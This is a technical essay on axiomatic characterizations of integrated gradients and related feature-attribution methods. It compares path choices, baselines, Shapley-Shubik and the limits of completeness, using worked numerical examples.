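Bushnaq and colleagues' experiments can't show whether integrated gradients was the right choice, because they used it for both the new coordinates and the principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) they compared them with. On CIFAR-10, the new coordinates needed fewer interactions to preserve accuracy. On GPT-2 small, a language model, they were no easier to interpret than the principal components. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that language models represent more features than a layer has dimensions.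 If so, the features don't form a coordinate system, and a rule for changing between coordinate systems can't determine how to divide credit among them.

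## Uniqueness once the path is given

A theorem that singles out integrated gradients (IG) must determine both the path from baseline to input and how to divide the change in output along it. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, by Cenwei Zhang and three co-authors, treats these problems separately. Their theorem takes a smooth path as given and proves that the line integral used by every path method is then the only way to divide the change. They choose the path afterwards, using a principle unrelated to credit.

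### The theorem and its proof

At time $t$ on the path $\gamma$, feature $i$ contributes its slope times its speed:

$$h_i(t)=\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t).$$

Zhang and colleagues call the function $h_i$ the feature's coordinate trace. The path must have a continuous velocity that is never zero. For each such path, they assume:

- Trace axiom: the credit to feature $i$ depends on the model only through $h_i$, and does so continuously.
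- Completeness: the credits sum to the change in output.
- Dummy, in a stronger form than before: if $h_i$ is zero along the whole path, feature $i$ gets zero.
- Linearity, for models explained along the same path.
- Reparametrization: travelling the same path at a different speed doesn't change the credits.

The uniqueness result also requires a condition called separability. For every model $F$ and feature $i$, there must be a model $G$ in which feature $i$ contributes exactly what it does in $F$ at each point along the path, and no other feature contributes anything.

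The proof takes this $G$. By the trace axiom, feature $i$ gets the same credit in $F$ and $G$. By dummy, every other feature gets zero in $G$, so completeness gives feature $i$ the whole change:

$$A_i(F)=A_i(G)=G(x)-G(x')=\int_0^1h_i(t)\,dt .$$

The last step follows from the chain rule, since $h_i$ is the only contribution to the change in $G$. The argument does not use linearity, continuity or reparametrization.

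On the path $(t^2,t)$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the running example $x_1x_2^2$ has slope $t^2$ in $x_1$. This equals the current value of $x_1$, so $x_1$ contributes the same amount as it would in the model $x_1^2/2$. The slope in $x_2$ is $2t^3$, which matches the model $x_2^4/2$. Each of these models depends on one feature and rises by 1/2, so the credits are $(1/2,\,1/2)$. On the straight line, the corresponding models are $x_1^3/3$ and $2x_2^3/3$, which give IG's $(1/3,\,2/3)$. If a feature moves steadily in one direction, we can always build $G$ from that feature alone, because its value determines the position on the path.

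The path may also double back, since the proof does not rely on comparing signs or on non-decreasing positivity (NDP), but it must not cross itself. If it loops back to a point, the output is the same at both visits, so the credits from the loop sum to zero, and a rule that skips the loop or counts it twice still satisfies all five axioms. Separability fails on such a path. On the lap around the unit square in the earlier counterexample, $x_1$ contributes $-1$ in total to $x_1x_2^2$. No model can have that as its only contribution, because its output would have to differ between two visits to the same point.

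### How much the trace axiom assumes

Zhang and colleagues argue that the trace axiom is part of what credit along a path means. If a feature's credit changed while its contributions stayed the same, the credit would have to depend on information about something else.

The trace axiom excludes methods that people have proposed. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a family of methods that divide each small change in output among the features, using weights computed from the slopes. IG's weights are roughly proportional to the slopes, and those of Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI) are proportional to their squares. For the model $x_1+2x_2$ on the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, IG gives $(1,2)$ and IDGI gives $(0.6,\,2.4)$. IDGI therefore gives the first feature 0.6 in this model, but it gives that feature 1 in the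 model $x_1$ alone. The trace axiom forbids this difference because the feature contributes the same amount at every moment in both models. The 2026 paper is about choosing optimal weights, but accepting the trace axiom already fixes them.

The trace axiom is redundant if we keep linearity and the stronger dummy axiom. When feature $i$ contributes the same in two models, it contributes nothing to their difference. The stronger dummy axiom then gives it zero credit for the difference, so by linearity it gets equal credit in the two models. We can therefore make the substantial assumption in either the trace axiom or the stronger dummy axiom. With only the ordinary dummy axiom and no trace axiom, a rule could always use the straight line between the path's end points, or Shapley-Shubik, regardless of the given path.

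I think the assumption is mild for someone who has already decided to explain a prediction along one particular path. The model's slope in a feature times that feature's speed along the path is the obvious measure of the feature's contribution at a given moment, and these contributions already add up to the right total. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer IG to any other path method. Someone who averages the credits from $(t,t^2)$ and $(t^2,t)$ can accept the assumption for each curve. The complaint in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that characterizations fix the path in advance is correct for this theorem.

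### Choosing the path by least-action transport

To choose the path, Zhang and colleagues start from two probability distributions, a reference such as random noise and the distribution of real data. A flow moves the first into the shape of the second, as if it were rearranging a pile of sand. If $\rho_t$ is the distribution at time $t$ and $v_t$ the velocity at each point, the flow's kinetic action is

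$$\int_0^1\!\!\int |v_t(y)|^2\,d\rho_t(y)\,dt .$$

Zhang and colleagues choose the flow with the least action and explain an input along the path of the grain that ends there. Once a grain's start and end are fixed, moving it in a straight line at constant speed takes the least action. The least-action flow pairs starts with ends so that the average squared distance is as small as possible. The ideal path to an input $x$ is therefore the straight line from its partner $x^*$, and the attributions are IG's with baseline $x^*$, as they acknowledge. Their principle selects a baseline for each input, and the straight-line path follows from it.

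A simple case makes me doubt that the pairing gives a sensible baseline in general. Suppose the reference is standard normal noise, and the data are independent normal features with variance 1 and means $m_i$. The least-action flow shifts every point by the means, so the baseline for $x$ is $x-m$. In a linear model, the credit for feature $i$ is then its weight times $m_i$ for every input, so every borrower gets the same explanation. If the lender has also standardized the data to mean zero, the baseline equals the input and every credit is zero. Photographs are very different from independent normal features, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that least action is always the best principle. Still, the pairing can leave what is unusual about an input in the baseline, where it gets no credit.

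Nobody can compute the ideal flow for photographs. Zhang and colleagues approximate it with Rectified Flow, a generative model that learns velocities carrying noise to images, and run it backwards from a photograph to find the baseline. A second round of training, called Reflow, uses the pairs produced by the first flow and tends to straighten the paths. In a ten-dimensional test with normal distributions, where the optimum is known, the first flow's action was 22% above the optimum, and Reflow cut the excess to 0.2%. Reflow is not guaranteed to reach the optimum in general.

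The stability experiment trained both versions with three random seeds and compared the heat maps. Reflow raised the structural similarity between maps, which is 1 for identical ones, from 0.72 to 0.91. The rank correlation between features rose from 0.66 to 0.88, and the variance per pixel fell from 0.0032 to 0.0010. The action fell by only about 5%, well within its standard deviation. Reflow can change the baselines as well as the paths, so the comparison doesn't show which change made the maps more stable, and stable maps can still be wrong.

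The deletion experiments replace the pixels with the most credit step by step and average the score of the predicted class, so lower is better. With black replacement pixels on CIFAR-10, the average was 0.456 for the transport method, 0.670 for IG and 0.444 for a path from a diffusion model, but the standard deviations were close to 1. On CelebA-HQ, a set of face photographs, the averages were 0.184, 0.188 and 0.175, in the same order.

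A smaller test on CIFAR-10 separates the baseline from the path. It also includes an insertion score, which is better when higher.

| Method | Deletion, black | Deletion, blur | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, usual baseline | 0.1825 | 0.3866 | 0.4179 |
| IG, baseline from the flow | 0.1727 | 0.3010 | 0.4286 |
| Learned path, same baseline | 0.1795 | 0.3134 | 0.4303 |

Changing only the baseline improves all three scores. Following the learned path instead of the straight line then makes both deletion scores slightly worse and the insertion score slightly better. This is consistent with the baseline accounting for most of the improvement, and the learned paths in the main CIFAR-10 experiment were only about 2% longer than straight lines.

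### Paths that depend on the model

The transport path doesn't depend on the model being explained, so the method stays linear. The same is true of Spectral IG, which Kim, Lee and colleagues introduced in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026). It uses a singular value decomposition to split the difference between image and baseline into components, then adds the strongest ones first. Kim and colleagues remark that the standard axioms constrain the attribution rule and not the path, but NDP does constrain the path, and Spectral IG violates it. For a two-by-two image with rows $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$ and a black baseline, their default settings brighten the black pixel to about 0.41 before darkening it again.

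Other methods let the model choose the path. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, wanted to avoid steep regions that add noise to heat maps. At each step, Guided IG moves only the features with the smallest slopes, ignoring signs, until every feature reaches its input value. Here is what it does to three models between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$:

| Model | Path | Credits |
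|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | diagonal, since the slopes stay tied | (1/2, 1/2) |
| $x_1$ | $x_2$ first | (1, 0) |
| $x_1x_2+x_1$ | $x_2$ first | (2, 0) |

Linearity requires the last row to be the sum of the other two, $(3/2,\,1/2)$. Adding $x_1$ to the product changed the path, and with it the credits for the product. In general, if $\gamma_F$ is the path chosen for $F$, linearity would need

$$A^{\gamma_{F+G}}(F)+A^{\gamma_{F+G}}(G)=A^{\gamma_F}(F)+A^{\gamma_G}(G),$$

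and there is usually no reason for the two sides to agree.

The NDP theorem of Lundstrom and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. Guided IG satisfies completeness and dummy, and it satisfies NDP because no feature reverses direction. If it were also linear, it would have to be an average over monotone paths with probabilities that don't depend on the model. Linearity is therefore the axiom that excludes Guided IG from the uniqueness theorems. The fixed-path theorem requires linearity only among models with the same path, so it doesn't exclude Guided IG. Kapishnikov and colleagues left additivity for further study.

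Guided IG provably preserves symmetry. This doesn't contradict the single-path theorem of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, which covers only methods that use the same path for every model. Guided IG breaks affine scale invariance, because it chooses its path by comparing slopes, and slopes depend on units. For $(x_1+1)(x_2+2)$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, its attributions are $(3,1)$, but if $x_2$ is recorded in a unit ten times as large, they become $(2,2)$.

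In the Guided IG paper's experiments on ImageNet photographs, Guided IG's maps matched regions that people had marked better than IG's did (0.712 against 0.655 for one classifier, where 1 is perfect). On a model that grades diabetic eye disease, Guided IG scored 0.619 and IG scored 0.833. Forcing the path back to the straight line at 20 points raised Guided IG's score to 0.863.

### The path of least resistance

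Salek and Enguehard offer an axiom to justify a model-dependent path. In Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, the length of a path is the total amount by which the output moves along it, counting both rises and falls. Their method, Geodesic IG, integrates along a shortest path. The axiom, No-Cancellation Completeness, requires

$$\sum_i|A_i(x,x',F)|=|F(x)-F(x')| .$$

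Their claim that a path satisfies the axiom if and only if it is a shortest path is false in both directions. For $x_1-x_2$, every path from $(0,0)$ to $(3,2)$ gives credits $(3,-2)$. The absolute credits sum to 5 while the output changes by 1, so even the shortest path fails the axiom. Conversely, for the model $x_1$, a path that goes from 0 to 2 and back to 1 gives a credit of 1, which satisfies the axiom, but its length is 3 instead of 1. The proof assumes that a shortest path always moves in the direction of steepest change, but for $x_1-x_2$, a path that moves in that direction from $(0,0)$ can't reach $(3,2)$.

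Requiring the shortest path doesn't give a unique attribution either, because every path on which the output never reverses direction has the same minimal length. For $x_1x_2^2$, every monotone path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ qualifies, including IG's straight line, so $x_1$ can still get any credit from 0 to 1.

I also don't see why cancellation should be forbidden. If a borrower's income raises a credit score by 3 and missed payments lower it by 2, an explanation ought to show both. Salek and Enguehard worried about a different case, in which IG gave large opposite credits to inputs in a region where the model was nearly flat. That may well be a defect, but the axiom also bans opposite credits that are correct.

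Their experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. On 100 photographs, masking the pixels that Geodesic IG ranked highest reduced the predicted probability more than masking IG's top pixels did, with summary scores of 0.27 and 0.21. They gave no confidence intervals. Each Geodesic IG explanation took about 14 minutes, compared with about a second for IG. The program used an approximation that doesn't minimize the path's length, so the result is better evidence for avoiding steep regions than for using shortest paths.

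### Sending credit to causes

Causal integrated gradients satisfies the linearity axiom but not the dummy axiom. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Causal Integrated Gradients* for data in which some features cause others, such as genes that regulate other genes. A user supplies the causal graph, and a separate model learns how each feature depends on its causes. The method uses IG's straight-line path but moves part of each feature's credit to its causes.

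Suppose the model is $x_2$, both features go from 0 to 1, and $x_1$ causes 0.8 of every unit of $x_2$. IG gives $(0,1)$, but the causal method gives $(0.8,\,0.2)$ even though the model never uses $x_1$. This violates both the ordinary dummy axiom and the stronger one in the fixed-path theorem. The method still satisfies linearity because neither the graph nor the learned dependence changes with the model. Michiels and colleagues think linearity matters mainly for ensembles, whose combined attributions then equal the weighted sum of their members' attributions.

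They call the method a path method, but it doesn't meet the definition used for the uniqueness theorems, because every path method under that definition satisfies dummy and this one doesn't. Sensitivity(a) guarantees some credit to a feature that changes the output by itself. They prove it only for the direct part of the credit, and the total can fail it. For example, if $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1 while $x_2$ stays at 0, the output of the model $x_1-1.25x_2$ rises by 1. With the same causal link, $x_1$ gets a direct credit of 1 and an indirect credit of $-1$, so its total is 0 and $x_2$ gets all the credit even though it didn't change.

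Michiels and colleagues break dummy deliberately, which is the right choice for some questions. They say their method is meant to recover causes in the data, not to debug a model. On synthetic data with known causes, the method's ranking of the root causes agreed almost perfectly with their true effects, while IG's ranking agreed much less closely. On cells stimulated with interferon, the method ranked the responsive regulatory genes higher than IG did, but IG was better at finding the genes whose activity differed most between stimulated and control cells. A biologist looking for regulators may want to credit a gene that the model ignores, but crediting an ignored feature would mislead an auditor checking whether a lender's model uses postcodes.

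## From uniqueness to preference

A uniqueness theorem shows that integrated gradients (IG) is the only method with certain properties. Turning this into a reason to use IG takes an argument with three premises:

- An acceptable attribution method satisfies every axiom on some list.
- Only IG satisfies the whole list.
- An explanation should give one number per feature, measured against a baseline, and the numbers should sum to the change in output.

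If all of these are true, anyone who wants to explain a prediction should use IG. The repaired theorems prove, for several lists of axioms, that IG is the only method that satisfies the whole list. The remaining disputes are whether the axioms are compulsory and whether an explanation should take this form.

People had already argued this way for the Shapley value. Sundararajan and Najmi objected that the Shapley theorem is about games, and that there are many ways to turn a model into a game. One common way defines the worth of a group of features as the model's average output over the training examples that share the input's values for those features. Suppose the training examples are $(1,1)$ and $(1,2)$ in equal numbers, plus a very rare $(5,5)$, and the model is $x_2^2$. The output at $(5,5)$ is 25 and the average output is about 2.5. Fixing either feature at 5 leaves only the example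 $(5,5)$, so whichever feature is fixed first gets the whole difference, about 22.5. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature about 11.25, although the model ignores $x_1$. These attributions satisfy the Shapley axioms for the game but violate the dummy axiom for the model.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression. The model used only three of its ten features, but the other seven also got credit. The IG theorems avoid this problem because their axioms are about the model itself.

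### Compulsory or desirable?

A uniqueness theorem rules out every other method because each violates at least one axiom, however slightly. It doesn't measure the violation or account for what the other method does better. The theorem is enough to justify preferring IG if the axioms are compulsory, but users of IG don't treat them that way.

In practice, a program replaces IG's integral with a sum over points on the line. For the running example $x_1x_2^2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, using the point at the end of each of 20 equal steps gives attributions of $(0.359,\,0.718)$. They add up to 1.076, while completeness requires 1.

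Averaging the attributions from the curves $(t,t^2)$ and $(t^2,t)$ gives $x_1$ a credit of 0.35, which is closer to IG's exact 1/3 than the 20-point sum is, and satisfies completeness exactly. The proportionality theorem excludes this average because of the small error seen in the earlier fund example. The sum's error shrinks as the number of points grows (300 points give $x_1$ a credit of 0.335), while the two-curve average never satisfies proportionality. But if a small violation of completeness is acceptable in practice, it's hard to see why a small violation of proportionality should disqualify a method.

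If the axioms are only desirable, choosing a method means weighing violations against each other, and none of the theorems supplies the weights.

### Demand monotonicity

Some desirable properties also count against IG. Demand monotonicity applies when the model never falls as feature $i$ rises. It requires that raising the feature by any $h>0$, with everything else fixed, not lower its credit:

$$A_i(x+he_i,\,x',\,F)\;\ge\;A_i(x,\,x',\,F),$$

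where $e_i$ is a step of one unit in feature $i$. IG violates this in the earlier example of a loan equal to the smaller of income and collateral, where income loses all its credit once it exceeds the collateral.

The kink in that model is not the cause. Two electrical resistors in parallel have a combined resistance of

$$F(x_1,x_2)=\frac{x_1x_2}{x_1+x_2},$$

which is smooth everywhere except at zero. Take zero as the baseline and let both resistors be 1 ohm. The combined resistance is 0.5, and IG gives each resistor 0.25. Replacing the first resistor with one of 4 ohms raises the combined resistance to 0.8, but IG lowers the first resistor's credit to 0.16 and gives the other 0.64. For this model, IG's credit for $x_1$ is $x_1$ times the slope at the input, and once $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$, the slope falls faster than $x_1$ grows. Shapley-Shubik gives half to each resistor, so the first one's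 credit rises from 0.25 to 0.4.

Violating demand monotonicity is a serious defect in cost sharing, because it lets a participant cut their bill by demanding more. How much it matters for explanations depends on whether people compare them across inputs. An engineer who explains one photograph once may never notice, but a bank that sends each customer a new explanation every year may well have to explain why a feature's attribution fell when its value rose.

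The conflict between demand monotonicity and proportionality doesn't come from a flaw in IG that a better method could avoid. Friedman and Moulin considered four axioms for cost-sharing methods that are additive in the cost function and satisfy dummy. Besides these two, they included scale invariance, which is the cost-sharing version of affine scale invariance (ASI), and a cap on each share when the goods are of the same kind. Only three pairs of these axioms are compatible:

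| Pair of axioms | Methods that satisfy both |
|---|---|
| Scale invariance and proportionality | Aumann-Shapley, the counterpart of IG |
| Scale invariance and demand monotonicity | averages over the orders of the participants, including Shapley-Shubik |
| Demand monotonicity and the cap | serial cost sharing |
| Any other pair | none |

The axiom sets in the first and third rows each single out one method, and adding symmetry to the second singles out Shapley-Shubik. So a supporter of any of these methods can make the same argument from uniqueness. Preferring IG requires preferring proportionality to demand monotonicity, and the theorem doesn't help with that choice.

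### Small changes with large effects

Because only IG satisfies certain lists of axioms, no method can satisfy one of these lists and also have a property that IG lacks, such as continuity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists continuity among the axioms for attribution methods, along with the stronger Lipschitz condition, under which credits change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. IG violates both on networks with kinks. In the earlier example by Lundstrom and colleagues, where the model is $|x_1-x_2|$, an arbitrarily small change in the input can make a credit jump by 2.

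Shapley-Shubik satisfies both conditions on every ReLU network. Suppose the network's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Shapley-Shubik averages differences between two outputs, each computed at a point that takes some coordinates from the input and the rest from the baseline. If the input moves by a distance $\delta$, each of these points moves by at most $\delta$, so each difference changes by at most $2L\delta$, and so does the average.

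Smoothing the kink makes IG continuous but may not help much in practice. If we replace the ReLU in the loan model by a softplus with $\alpha=100$, IG's credit for income still falls from 0.82 to 0.14 as income rises from 0.95 to 1.05. Two borrowers with almost the same income and loan would get very different explanations.

IG can also react strongly to tiny changes in the model. Implementation invariance requires equal credits for two networks that compute the same function. One might reasonably also want nearly equal credits for two networks whose outputs are nearly equal everywhere. But suppose we add

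$$\frac{\sin\!\big(10{,}000\,(x_1-x_2)\big)}{100}$$

to $x_1x_2^2$. No output changes by more than 0.01, but on the diagonal the added term has a slope of 100 in $x_1$ and $-100$ in $x_2$. IG's attributions go from $(0.33,\,0.67)$ to about $(100.3,\,-99.3)$. The Shapley-Shubik credits change by at most 0.02.

A defender of IG can reply that the modified model does have steep slopes, and that an explanation should reveal them. This is fair if the slopes matter to the user, but on photographs they often look like noise. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen observe in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (2026) that IG's heat maps often place strongly positive and strongly negative pixels side by side, even in nearly uniform parts of a picture.

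### Splitting features into steps

A stronger defence of IG is that Shapley-Shubik gets its stability by ignoring everything between baseline and input. As the running example showed, Shapley-Shubik's credits approach IG's when each feature's change is split into ever finer steps, with each step treated as a separate player. Belahcen and Mussard (2026) prove this for smooth models in *Aumann-SHAP* and use it to explain the difference between a rejected loan applicant and an altered version of the same applicant who would be accepted.

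In one test, they add a separate feature to the running example, giving $x_1x_2^2+x_3$. They call the limit, in which $x_1$ gets 1/3 of the joint term, the "ground truth" and describe the equal split as permanently biased. But the limit is IG's own answer, so agreement with it is not evidence for IG. A supporter of Shapley-Shubik would call 1/2 the truth and say that splitting the features introduces the bias.

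The theorem is more useful for showing where the two methods differ. Both apply the same rule, but the players are whole features in Shapley-Shubik and tiny steps in IG. Tiny steps make sense for income, because an applicant can earn slightly more, but less sense for a checking account, which an applicant either has or doesn't have.

Belahcen and Mussard's introductory example has this difficulty. The applicant has no checking account and a poor credit history, and both features switch. For categorical features, Belahcen and Mussard prescribe replacing the model's output at an intermediate value with a weighted average of its outputs at the two end values. Doing this for both features makes the model multilinear, and on multilinear functions IG and Shapley-Shubik agree, so the joint effect should split equally. They report 0.114 for the account and 0.018 for the credit history. This suggests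 the program evaluated the model at values no applicant can have, such as half a checking account.

Their experiments also show how often the choice of players matters. The two methods ranked the features differently for 17 of 138 low-scoring applicants (12.3%). On average only two or three features changed per applicant, so few rankings were possible. Another test, on a single pair of images, turned a handwritten 1 into a 7 by changing pixels in order of credit. The classifier's probability for 7 reached one half after four pixels with the stepwise method and after five with Shapley-Shubik. Over the whole test, the two methods' average scores were 0.893 and 0.892.

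Schut and colleagues connect the two methods differently. They put the features in a random order, divide them into groups of $m$, move each group in turn along a straight line, and average the credits over all orders. Groups of one feature give Shapley-Shubik, and a single group of all the features gives IG. They prove that every method in this family satisfies eight axioms: implementation invariance, completeness, sensitivity(a), dummy, linearity, symmetry, non-decreasing positivity (NDP) and ASI.

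With only two features, the family contains just the two familiar methods. Adding a third feature that the model ignores makes groups of two possible. For $x_1x_2^2$, the credits are then:

| Group size | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Shapley-Shubik) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 4/9 | 5/9 |
| 3 (IG) | 1/3 | 2/3 |

For groups of two, the first group is equally likely to be any pair. $x_1$ gets 1/3 if it moves with $x_2$, 0 if it moves with the unused feature, and 1 if $x_2$ moves with the unused feature, so its average is 4/9.

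Someone who accepts all eight axioms can therefore still choose among these answers. Requiring that an unused feature not affect the other features' credits would exclude the middle row. With only $x_1$ and $x_2$, a group size of 2 gives IG's $(1/3,\,2/3)$, but adding an unused feature changes those credits. IG and Shapley-Shubik both meet the requirement, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

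The family also weakens the practical argument made for IG in 2017, that Shapley-Shubik takes too much computation for images. Schut and colleagues average over a random sample of orders with large groups. The resulting heat maps closely resembled sampled Shapley-Shubik maps and were orders of magnitude faster to compute. On three image classifiers, their method also had a better deletion score than nine configurations of existing methods. But the deletion test may favour methods close to Shapley-Shubik, which computes its credits from the same kind of pictures that deletion creates, where only some pixels have their original values.

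### The choice of baseline

Every uniqueness theorem takes the baseline as given, and changing it can affect the credits as much as changing the method. For $x_1x_2^2$ at input $(1,1)$, consider three baselines at which the output is 0:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | IG credits |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 0 | $(1/3,\,2/3)$ |
| $(1,0)$ | 0 | $(0,\,1)$ |
| $(0,1)$ | 0 | $(1,\,0)$ |

From the baseline $(s,0)$, IG gives $x_1$ a credit of $(1-s)/3$, and from $(0,s)$ it gives $(1+s+s^2)/3$. As $s$ goes from 0 to 1, these cover every credit from 0 to 1. Completeness, linearity, dummy and NDP allow exactly this range when the baseline is fixed at $(0,0)$. The additional axioms reduce the range to a single number, but the choice of baseline can restore all of it. The 2017 advice to choose a baseline with a score near zero doesn't help here, because all of these baselines score exactly zero.

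*Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes the same point with the model $x_1x_2$ and treats the different answers as correct for different questions. This works well for a loan decision. A baseline of $(0,0)$ compares the applicant with someone who has neither income nor collateral, and $(1,0)$ compares them with someone who has the same income but no collateral. The lender can ask whichever question is relevant. With a photograph, however, few people have a question that calls for a black baseline instead of a white or blurred one.

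A common response is to average IG over many baselines. Lundstrom and colleagues extend several axioms to this case. For example, completeness now requires the credits to sum to the output at the input minus the average output over the baselines. They prove that averaged IG satisfies the extended axioms, but not that it is the only method that does. Even if it were, someone would still have to choose the distribution of baselines. An equal mixture of the baselines $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ gives $(1/2,\,1/2)$ for $x_1x_2^2$, which is the Shapley-Shubik answer from $(0,0)$.

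### Doubts about completeness

Sundararajan and Najmi treat completeness as part of how the attribution problem is framed, since the aim is to divide up a difference in output. But a borrower who was refused a loan may want to know what to change, which is a different problem.

Completeness and dummy make that question hard to answer. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, point out that together these axioms completely determine the credits for a model of a single feature. That feature gets the difference between the outputs at the two end points, whatever the model does in between. Now add linearity. Let $h(x_i)$ be any function of one feature that has the same value at the baseline and the input. All its credits are zero, so

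$$A(x,x',F+h)=A(x,x',F).$$

The term $3x_1(1-x_1)$ is zero at both the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,1)$, so every method that satisfies the three axioms gives the attributions $(1,1)$ both for the model $x_1+x_2$ and for the same model with this term added. But the slope in $x_1$ at the input is 1 in the original model and $-2$ in the modified one, so a small rise in $x_1$ helps the borrower under the first and hurts them under the second.

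We can do the same for any model with a non-zero slope by choosing $h$ so that the slope changes sign. This pairs each model with another that has the same credits but responds to a small change in the opposite direction. A prediction of that response from the credits alone must be the same for both models, so it is right for exactly one of them. If both models are equally likely, the prediction is right half the time.

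Bilodeau and colleagues published an impossibility theorem of this kind in 2024. As Schut and colleagues summarize it, linear and complete methods can do no better than random guessing at recourse (finding changes that improve the output) or at detecting spurious features. With the axioms as defined here, the result also requires dummy. Without dummy, a method could credit feature 1 with the output's slope with respect to that feature at the input, and credit feature 2 with the rest of the change in output. This method would be linear and complete, and feature 1's credit would show whether a small increase in that feature improves the output.

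The same construction creates a problem for audits. If a lender's model is $x_2+x_1(1-x_1)$ and $x_1$ encodes the applicant's postcode, the postcode gets zero credit when $x_1$ is 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, even though the model uses it. An auditor therefore cannot treat zero credit as proof that the model ignores postcodes. A non-zero credit does show that the model uses the postcode somewhere, because the dummy axiom gives zero credit to any variable the model ignores.

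This favours simpler tools for these tasks, not Shapley-Shubik, which satisfies the same three axioms. Computing the slope at the input, or evaluating the model again with a slightly different income, directly answers the borrower's question about small changes. Completeness excludes the slope as an attribution method, which is reasonable for dividing up a difference but unhelpful for finding out what to change.

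Schut and colleagues reply that the theorem limits performance on some tasks but not all, and cite their method's deletion scores as evidence. They agree with Bilodeau and colleagues that users should specify what they want to learn and then check whether a method's axioms fit that purpose. The case for IG therefore depends on what the user wants to learn.

Requiring one number per feature also loses information about interactions. With baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, both IG and Shapley-Shubik give $(1/2,\,1/2)$ for $x_1x_2$ and for $(x_1+x_2)/2$. Yet raising one feature alone from 0 to 1 changes the average but not the product. Attributions that treat the two features alike and sum to 1 must be $(1/2,\,1/2)$ in both cases, so they cannot show this difference.

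### Starting again from linearity

Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that completeness and dummy are too restrictive. They prove that when a model is nearly linear, all methods that satisfy both axioms, along with linearity and a stability condition, give nearly the same credits, which are close to the slopes times the distances from the baseline. The gap can be larger when the model is more curved. They suggest that every method that satisfies the axioms may therefore share the known faults of this slope-based method, such as a tendency to highlight edges in images.

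However, IG fails their stability condition, which requires the credits to change by at most a fixed multiple of the largest change in the model's output. The sine example above violates this. IG does satisfy a similar bound, because the average slope along a line can't differ much from the slope at its end if the slopes barely change. Neither bound is very informative for deep networks. A ReLU network has sharp bends, so the curvature of smooth models grows without limit as they approximate it more closely.

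Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity from the original axioms. Their method starts with the simplest possible models, which output 1 inside a rectangular box and 0 outside it. They choose credits for these models directly, build up other models from many small boxes, and add up the credits. With two features between 0 and 1, one natural choice leads to

$$A_1=\int_0^1F(x_1,y)\,dy,\qquad A_2=\int_0^1F(y,x_2)\,dy .$$

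Each feature gets the model's average output with that feature held at its input value and the other free to vary. For $x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$, this gives $(1/3,\,1/2)$. These values do not add up to the model's output of 1, and the method does not require them to. But the same formula gives each feature a credit of 1 for a model that always outputs 1, and it gives $x_1$ a credit of 1/2 for the model $x_2$. The values describe typical outputs, so it is misleading to read them as contributions. Other choices for the boxes give other methods, so the user still has to decide what counts as a good explanation, but by choosing boxes instead of axioms.

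### How researchers use the theorems

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn take the less common axioms in their theorems, such as proportionality and symmetric monotonicity, to indicate contexts in which IG is preferable. They doubt that there is a single best method and expect that properties suited to other contexts will exclude IG. On this view, uniqueness supports recommending IG when the axioms suit the context. A bank whose features are parts of one total, for example, has a reason to use IG, and by the theorem no other method satisfies all the axioms.

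*Local Additive Feature Attribution* goes somewhat further and argues that the case for IG is stronger because several axiom lists lead to it, although IG still rests on assumptions. Agreement is more persuasive when the lists are independent, but these overlap heavily. Almost all of them include linearity and completeness, and symmetric monotonicity implies proportionality. Agreement among lists would also support Shapley-Shubik, which has several characterizations, based on demand monotonicity, on strong monotonicity and on equal division of pure interactions.

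The original error also persists in recent work. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* presents the 2017 axioms as singling out IG within the classes of methods that its cited papers consider. The 2017 paper considered path methods, but IG is not the only path method that satisfies those axioms, since the power path described earlier does too. In 2024, Bushnaq and colleagues relied on a proof sketch that left out NDP, two years after Lundstrom and colleagues had shown that it was needed.

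The wording of the corrections may add to the confusion. In the abstract of their 2022 paper, Lundstrom and colleagues write that adding NDP establishes "the uniqueness claims". A reader could easily take this to mean that NDP makes IG unique, but the theorem yields all averages of monotone path methods, including Shapley-Shubik. In the abstract of their 2025 paper, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call IG the unique method for four sets of axioms. For the set with symmetry and ASI, this is true only among single monotone paths, a condition given in the paper's summary table but not in the abstract.

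These papers are too few to show how common such mistakes are. Schut and colleagues cite the same literature without making these mistakes. They prove that their method satisfies eight axioms but do not claim that it is the only method that does.
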